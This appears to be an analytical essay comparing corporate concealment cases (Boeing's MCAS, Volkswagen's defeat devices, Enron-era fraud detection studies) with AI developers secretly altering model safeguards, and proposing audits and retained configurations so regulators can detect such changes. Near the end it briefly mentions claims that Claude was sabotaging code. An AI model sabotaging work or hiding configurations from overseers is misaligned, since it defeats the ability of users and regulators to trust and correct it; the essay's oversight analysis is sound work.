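On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The pilots repeatedly raised the nose, but MCAS lowered it again more than 20 times before the plane hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. Boeing and the FAA then told pilots how to respond to such a failure, and Boeing told airlines about MCAS. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar failure, killing all 157 people aboard.

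China grounded the aircraft the next day, and the FAA followed on March 13. U.S. airlines could not fly it again for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once per event, and the FAA required simulator training. By January 2020, Boeing estimated its costs at more than $18 billion.

Paul Cassell, a lawyer for the victims' families, argues in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that honest disclosure would have led to training that prevented both crashes. Judge Reed O'Connor, who oversaw the criminal case, concluded that Boeing's fraud had directly harmed the passengers. Both claims are plausible, particularly for the Lion Air flight, whose pilots did not know that MCAS existed.

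The Ethiopian crash makes it less certain. Its pilots had received the warning issued after the first crash and initially followed part of it by switching off the electric control of the stabiliser. They could not then move the stabiliser by hand at such high speed, and when they switched the power back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. A paragraph in a manual was not enough, though simulator practice might have been. A less powerful MCAS that compared two sensors would have been safer than either.

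### How the criminal case against Boeing ended

Prosecutors charged Boeing in January 2021 with conspiring to defraud the FAA, but agreed to drop the charge after three years if the company paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance. Of that money, $1.77 billion was compensation for airlines, $500 million went to a fund for the victims' families, and $243.6 million was a fine.

In January 2024, two days before the three years were up, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May, prosecutors found that Boeing had broken the agreement. The company then agreed to plead guilty, but O'Connor rejected the terms. Under President Trump, the Justice Department stopped asking for a guilty plea, and in 2025 it offered Boeing a deal to avoid prosecution. According to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026), Boeing agreed to pay another $243.6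 million fine, put $444.5 million in a second fund for families, and spend $455 million on compliance, safety and quality.

Prosecutors argued that a jury might acquit Boeing if the case went to trial, according to WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026). Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025 because he believed the law gave him no choice, though he wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for the safety of passengers. An appeals court upheld the dismissal on March 31, 2026, and later refused to reconsider (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, May 2026), so Boeing has no criminal conviction for the concealment.

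In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle the SEC's claims that, after the crashes, it had misled investors about the plane's safety. But in a private suit over the same aircraft, an appeals court ruled that the investors had not met the requirements for suing as a group, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

### Trials of individuals

Forkner was the only person prosecuted over the 737 MAX. Prosecutors accused him of deceiving the FAA so that Boeing could sell more planes. His lawyers said that Boeing's engineers had not told him about the expansion of MCAS and that the company was making him a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after less than two hours of deliberation. His message about lying "unknowingly" could support either side, since it suggests that he noticed the mistake but had not made it on purpose.

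American courts convicted two Volkswagen employees. James Liang, an engineer, admitted attending meetings where colleagues hid the defeat device from regulators, and received 40 months in prison. Schmidt received seven years. Prosecutors also charged more senior people, but Germany does not normally extradite its citizens to the United States. In Germany, Audi's former chief executive Rupert Stadler confessed to fraud by negligence and received a suspended sentence in 2023. A court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers and engineers in 2025 and sentenced two of them to prison. Martin Winterkorn, who had led Volkswagen, denied wrongdoing, and his trial stopped because of his health.

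In both companies, many people contributed to the concealment, and each could say that someone else had designed the software, approved it or spoken to the regulator. An AI developer could divide the work the same way. If one team retrained a model for a defence agency, another wrote the system card and a third answered the regulator's questions, prosecutors might be able to prove that the company's statement was false, but not that any one employee had lied.

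### Different repairs to regulation

The European Union now tests emissions on real roads before it allows a new type of car on the market. ICCT (2014) described an EU working group that was already preparing road tests a year before Volkswagen's admission. The scandal increased the pressure to finish the rules, which took effect for new types in September 2017. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx on the road, because regulators allowed for measurement error and gave manufacturers time to adapt. A later EU law requires national authorities to test some cars already on the market, and lets the European Commission run its own checks and fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

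American regulators also changed their methods. A week after announcing the violation, the EPA said it would look for defeat devices in its routine checks, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. CARB told manufacturers that it would use enhanced tests on diesel cars. The agencies withheld some details of the new tests so that manufacturers could not program cars to recognise them.

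Congress responded to the MAX crashes mainly by requiring companies to disclose more. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, passed in December 2020, manufacturers of large aircraft must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a pilot's command, and how it can fail. A company that knowingly withholds this information faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The law also gives the FAA more control over company employees who approve designs on its behalf, forbids managers from interfering with them, and protects workers who report safety problems.

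A disclosure rule depends on the company's honesty, but a road test can reveal what the company left out. Some interference with company safety officials also continued. In September 2025, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly for interfering with these officials' independence.

### How an AI regulator would find out

A regulator that relies on an AI developer's own tests can learn about a secret configuration in three ways: the developer discloses it, an insider or customer reveals it, or the regulator measures the system in use. CARB learned about Volkswagen through the second and third. The FAA's training officials received no information in any of these ways until people had died.

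If a defence agency had its own undisclosed version of a model, the European Commission would be in the position the EPA was in. Tests of the public model would be accurate, as the dynamometer tests were, but they would describe a different configuration from the one the agency used.

The threat that worked against Volkswagen is also weaker for AI. A carmaker needs a new certificate every model year, so CARB could stop its sales by withholding one. AI developers do not need the Commission's approval before each release, so the Commission has to take action against a developer instead of waiting for the developer to satisfy it. A developer could therefore give vague answers for longer.

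A good objection to comparing AI with cars is that customers never hold a copy of a hosted model. Anyone could buy or rent a Volkswagen, and the manufacturer could not change that car during the drive, so the engineers could test the same vehicle in CARB's laboratory and then on the road. Access to a public chatbot is even cheaper, but the developer can change the system overnight or give one account a different version. If a tester reports a suspicious result in March, the developer may have replaced the configuration by April, and the tester cannot run the old one again.

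This objection applies much less to Boeing. No university could realistically buy a 737 MAX and make its sensors fail, and airlines that owned the plane had no reason to look for a system missing from the manual. A model on a classified network is similarly hard for outsiders to test, and its users may discover a dangerous change only when the model gives a bad answer.

A regulator could make hosted models more like cars by requiring developers to keep a copy of each deployed configuration, including its system prompt and filters, for several years. If a customer complained about an answer, the regulator could test the version that gave it. The regulator could also send requests through ordinary customer accounts without the developer's knowledge, much as European authorities now test cars taken from the market.

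## How often concealment is found out and what it costs

The cases described so far all came to light, so they cannot show how often concealment succeeds. They may also make exposure look more damaging than it usually is, since journalists give the largest scandals the most coverage. Economists have tried to estimate how much corporate fraud stays hidden, and have measured the cost of exposure across hundreds of companies.

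### What the fall of Arthur Andersen revealed

Arthur Andersen audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in late 2001. Andersen also audited about a fifth of large American public companies. After the scandal these companies had to find new auditors, who did not want to miss another fraud like Enron's. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also had good reason to search Andersen's former clients for fraud.

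Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, treated this as a natural experiment. They assumed that Andersen's clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, and that the extra scrutiny exposed all of their frauds. If a share f of companies in each group commits fraud, and people normally detect a share d of frauds, then f × d of the other companies will be exposed, compared with f of Andersen's former clients. Dividing the first by the second leaves d:

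detection rate = share of other companies exposed / share of former Andersen clients exposed

For example, if fraud came to light at 6% of former Andersen clients and 2% of other companies, the normal detection rate would be one third.

The researchers compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. Using four definitions of misconduct, they counted cases that began before the end of November 2001 and came out by the end of 2003.

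| Type of misconduct | Cases | Estimated share normally detected |
|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that auditors helped expose | 21 | 29% |
| Accounts the company had to restate, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| Securities fraud of any kind | 63 | 47% |
| Accounting cases brought by the SEC | 59 | 52% |

Their best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It combines the first two rows because new auditors were more likely to find accounting problems than other wrongdoing such as price-fixing.

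The assumption that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than others looks reasonable. Between 1998 and 2000, Andersen's clients did no worse than other companies on eight measures of fraud or suspicious accounting. From 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had faded, the two groups again had similar rates of exposed misconduct. This suggests that the scrutiny had exposed some misconduct that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had only sped up discovery, fewer cases should have come out among Andersen's former clients in those later years.

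The assumption that scrutiny exposed every fraud is almost certainly false, and any frauds it missed would make the true detection rate lower than a third. But a nervous new auditor might have demanded corrections for honest mistakes, which would make normal detection look worse than it was. Nearly all the securities fraud cases settled without anyone proving that the companies meant to deceive. The study is good evidence that a lot of misconduct stays hidden, but the exact share is much less certain.

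Using the 33% rate, Dyck and colleagues estimated that about 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Their method gives an estimate of the secrets that never came out, which Grimes had no way to count. But it does not give the chance of exposure per year, so a developer could not use it for p in Grimes's formula.

### Who exposes fraud

In an earlier study, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read roughly 800 news articles per case. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the Enron whistleblower, because the scandal was already emerging when her information came out.

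| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Media | 13% |
| Regulators outside the financial markets | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Giving more weight to cases with larger fines and settlements raised the media's share to 24%. The figure for employees may be too low, because an employee could have secretly tipped off a journalist or regulator who then got the credit.

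Employees often know about a fraud without looking for it, but exposing it can ruin their careers. Of the whistleblowers whose names became public, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their responsibilities change significantly. Many said they would not come forward again.

Money seems to encourage employees to expose fraud. Employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care, compared with 14% in other industries. The government pays for much American health care, so employees in that industry are more likely to qualify for a reward under the False Claims Act. Successful claimants in the sample received $46.7 million on average. The researchers found no evidence that the whistleblower protections in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made employees more likely to come forward. Auditors exposed 24% of frauds after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, up from 6% before, which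 is consistent with a new auditing standard that gave them more responsibility for finding fraud.

An AI developer's engineers have a financial incentive to expose a secret change that depends on whom the change deceives. An engineer might earn a False Claims Act reward for exposing a change hidden from a government agency, but probably not for exposing one the agency had asked for. The engineer could still report false statements made to investors to the SEC, which since 2010 has been able to pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in larger cases. But an engineer who owns shares in the developer might lose more from a fall in the share price than they gained from the reward.

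AI developers also have no equivalent of a financial auditor for most of their safeguards. An accountant who checks a developer's revenue has no reason to test how often its model refuses requests. In the fraud cases, regulators outside finance did more than the SEC to uncover wrongdoing. Similarly, California's air regulator, which routinely tested cars, helped expose Volkswagen's cheating. Few AI regulators yet test models routinely.

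### Measuring losses with share prices

Economists often use an event study to measure what exposure costs a company. They take the change in its share price on the day the news breaks and subtract the change in the wider market that day. If the company's shares fall by 12% while the market falls by 2%, they attribute the other 10 percentage points to the news. When a scandal produces several announcements, they add up the results for each.

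*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) applied this method to companies that American authorities had pursued for misstating their accounts. There were 585 such cases between 1978 and 2002. In cases with price data and an identifiable first piece of bad news, the shares fell by an average of 25% on the day of that news. For the 384 companies with enough data to study the causes, the average loss over all the announcements was 38%.

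The researchers divided the total loss of $152.5 billion into three parts:

| Cause | Amount | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fines and payments to shareholders who sued | $13.6 billion | 8.8% |
| Correction of a share price that false accounts had inflated | $37.4 billion | 24.5% |
| Lost reputation | $101.5 billion | 66.6% |

To estimate the correction, they took each company's largest asset write-off during the case and converted it into market value. For example, if a company wrote off $20 million, and investors typically valued companies in its industry at 1.4 times their assets, the correction would be $28 million. After subtracting the correction and the legal penalties, they counted whatever remained as lost reputation.

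Lost reputation came to more than seven times the legal penalties. Customers may buy less from a company they no longer trust, and lenders may charge it more. But the researchers' figure also includes the time managers spent on the investigation and the cost of new financial controls, which most people would not call reputation. Because the figure is calculated as a remainder, it also includes any error in the other two parts. If investors learned that the business had worse prospects than its corrected accounts suggested, the resulting fall in the company's value would count as lost reputation too.

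Some of the researchers' choices made the estimate lower than it might have been. They counted all of a company's largest write-off, even though some write-offs had nothing to do with the false accounts. About half of the 384 companies failed or left the stock market before their cases ended, and the data exclude any later losses. The remainder is so much larger than the fines that even fairly big errors would not change the conclusion that fines were the smaller cost.

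The sample makes exposure look worse than it would be for a typical secret, because it contains only cases that the authorities thought serious enough to pursue. But concealment can be expensive even when it works. Dyck and colleagues (2023) used earlier estimates that a company loses about 25% of its value when its fraud is exposed and 11% when the fraud stays hidden, because of the cost of covering it up. Hiding a change to a chatbot would probably cost less than falsifying accounts, but staff would still have to keep inaccurate documents consistent and avoid ordinary review.

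### Why polluters lose less reputation

Companies that break environmental law seem to escape most of this reputational loss. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that these companies' shares also fell, but by roughly as much as the legal penalties cost them. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the sample covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, but the researchers had documented fines for only 148.

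*Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis and got the same result. It also found no significant reputational loss, on average, for more recent violations. The average legal penalty had risen but had become smaller relative to the companies' market value, so violations had become a lighter burden for shareholders.

Economists usually explain the difference by who was harmed. A company that falsifies its accounts deceives investors and lenders, who can demand better terms or refuse to give it more money. A factory that pollutes a river mostly harms people downstream, who may never have bought anything from it. Its customers still get the product they paid for. Karpoff and colleagues' accounting study supports this explanation, because companies lost more reputation when they depended more on promises that customers and suppliers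 could not enforce with a written contract.

Many polluters had not lied to anyone, so the comparison can't separate the effect of dishonesty from the effect of who was harmed. The companies in the accounting study may have lost more because they were dishonest, regardless of who their victims were. Volkswagen's scandal involved both kinds of harm, since the company polluted the air everyone breathes and deceived buyers who thought their diesels were clean.

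If the usual explanation is right, an AI developer would lose most by secretly weakening the answers it gives to paying customers. A business that found out would have to wonder how many of the answers it had received were bad, and could move to a competitor. A developer that secretly loosened safeguards for a defence agency would be more like the polluter, because those harmed could include people who are not its customers, such as those under surveillance or in a war zone.

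Even if the agency itself was deceived, it might not punish the developer. *Defense Procurement Fraud, Penalties, and Contractor Influence* (Karpoff, Lee and Vendrzyk, 1999) found that the largest American defence contractors lost much less value than smaller ones when they were investigated for fraud. A military that depends on a supplier may have to keep buying from it. Officials will sometimes cut off an important AI supplier, as the Pentagon did when it excluded Anthropic, but that dispute was about limits the company had openly insisted on.

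### Damage to other companies

A scandal can also hurt companies that did nothing wrong. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) compared how US sales changed for other German carmakers and for non-German carmakers after Volkswagen admitted cheating. If the German companies' sales fell by 10% while the non-German companies' sales rose by 5%, this method would attribute a difference of about 15 percentage points to the scandal, assuming both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

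Bachmann and colleagues estimated that the Volkswagen scandal reduced the other German carmakers' annual sales by 34.6%. Using a model of how people choose between cars, they also estimated that buyers valued these companies' vehicles $2,057 less on average. An earlier version of the study, covering BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, found that damage to the shared reputation of German cars explained most of the decline. Some buyers also turned away from diesel in general. A smaller number switched from Volkswagen to another German brand, which offset part of the loss.

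Something similar could happen to AI developers if customers think of them as a group. Suppose a European hospital learned that one American developer had secretly given foreign customers a weaker model. The hospital might then distrust all American developers, since it could not easily check any of them. Each developer would suffer only part of the damage from its own secrecy, and honest competitors would have good reason to support outside audits.

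But a competitor can also gain if customers see it as an alternative to the company in trouble. Whether it gains or loses depends on whether customers blame one company or the whole industry.

### Did users leave OpenAI?

The best-known example of AI customers reacting to a dispute over safeguards followed OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, 2026. The analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that American uninstalls of ChatGPT's mobile app rose by 295% the next day, while new downloads fell by 13%. American downloads of Claude roughly doubled in two days, rising by 37% on the day of the agreement and by another 51% the day after.

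The usual explanation of reputational loss would not have predicted this reaction, because the ChatGPT that ordinary users had paid for had not changed. Some of them evidently cared what OpenAI sold to someone else. OpenAI had announced the agreement itself, so the reaction doesn't show what would have happened if a journalist had uncovered it a year later.

OpenAI's agreement was also only part of the news. OpenAI announced it late on February 27, probably after most of that day's extra downloads of Claude. Anthropic's public refusal of the Pentagon's terms had been in the headlines since the day before, and many people may have tried Claude out of approval or curiosity without deleting ChatGPT.

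A large percentage increase in deletions can also involve a small number of people. If 0.1% of users normally deleted the app each day, four times as many would be only 0.4%. Someone who deletes the app can still use ChatGPT in a browser, or reinstall the app a week later.

Claude's advantage lasted at least a few days. Appfigures, another company that tracks apps, estimated that Claude had about 149,000 new American downloads on March 2, compared with 124,000 for ChatGPT. But OpenAI reported about 900 million weekly ChatGPT users on the day it signed the agreement, and more than 900 million on March 31. These figures show no lasting fall in ChatGPT's use, but they are too rough to rule out a permanent loss of several million users offset by new users in other countries.

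There are no comparable public figures for Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard. Anthropic made it visible within two days, and the people most likely to object were AI researchers and software companies, whose use would barely affect phone app rankings.

Surveys are even less useful for measuring the effect of a particular event. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. These surveys were about companies in general and took place too early to show whether the disputes of 2026 changed anyone's mind.

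People use products from companies they distrust. ChatGPT's weekly users grew from about 400 million in February 2025 to about 900 million a year later, despite widespread distrust of the industry. A developer that lost some public trust when a secret change was exposed might therefore lose few users, at least while its product remained useful and the alternatives seemed no more trustworthy.

### How far the findings apply to AI developers

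The one-third detection rate cannot be applied directly to AI. It was estimated for large public companies, whose accounts are audited every year and whose shareholders' lawyers watch for sudden falls in the share price. Applied to the seven cases in public AI services described earlier, it would imply another 14 that nobody has found. But some of the seven were never really secret, and they are not a complete count of exposed changes.

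Secret changes to AI safeguards could be detected more or less often than corporate fraud, because AI developers have fewer professional inspectors but public chatbots have millions of users who may notice a change. Detection is probably rarer for models on classified networks than for public chatbots.

The evidence on costs is also hard to apply to AI companies, because event studies measure changes in share prices. OpenAI is still privately held, and investors revalue it only every few months, when it raises money. Too much else happens between funding rounds to isolate the effect of one scandal. Companies such as Google and Microsoft have daily share prices, but they are so large that most AI disputes would have no visible effect on those prices. A scandal that cost a $3 trillion company $3 billion would lower its share price by 0.1%, less than it moves on many ordinary days.

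Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so economists can now study how investors react to news about its safeguards. The claims later that month that Claude was sabotaging code are an obvious first case. But one company with a few weeks of price history would not give a reliable estimate, especially since many other things could affect its price so soon after listing.

Fast growth creates a similar problem for user data. Suppose a chatbot's user base would have grown by 5% in a month, but 3% of those users leave after a secret change is exposed. The total still rises by almost 2%, and the developer can truthfully announce a record. An outsider would need to know how fast the service would have grown otherwise to see the loss.

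Developers already have much of the data that would answer this. They could give independent researchers daily figures for cancellations, new accounts and spending, by country and customer type, for several months before and after an exposure. Researchers could then compare the affected developer with its competitors, as the Volkswagen study compared carmakers. To test the usual explanation directly, they could also check whether customers who had received weakened answers left more often than those who had only read about them.

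Estimating how many secret changes stay hidden would require something like the Andersen experiment. A regulator could choose deployments at random, audit them thoroughly and record every undisclosed change to their safeguards, including when it began. If it found such changes in 30 of 100 audited deployments, while users, journalists and employees had exposed changes in 6 of 100 similar deployments that it did not audit, the normal detection rate would be about 20%. Random selection would remove the doubt about whether the two groups had been equally honest to begin with. The result would apply only to commercial deployments unless the regulator could also audit classified ones.
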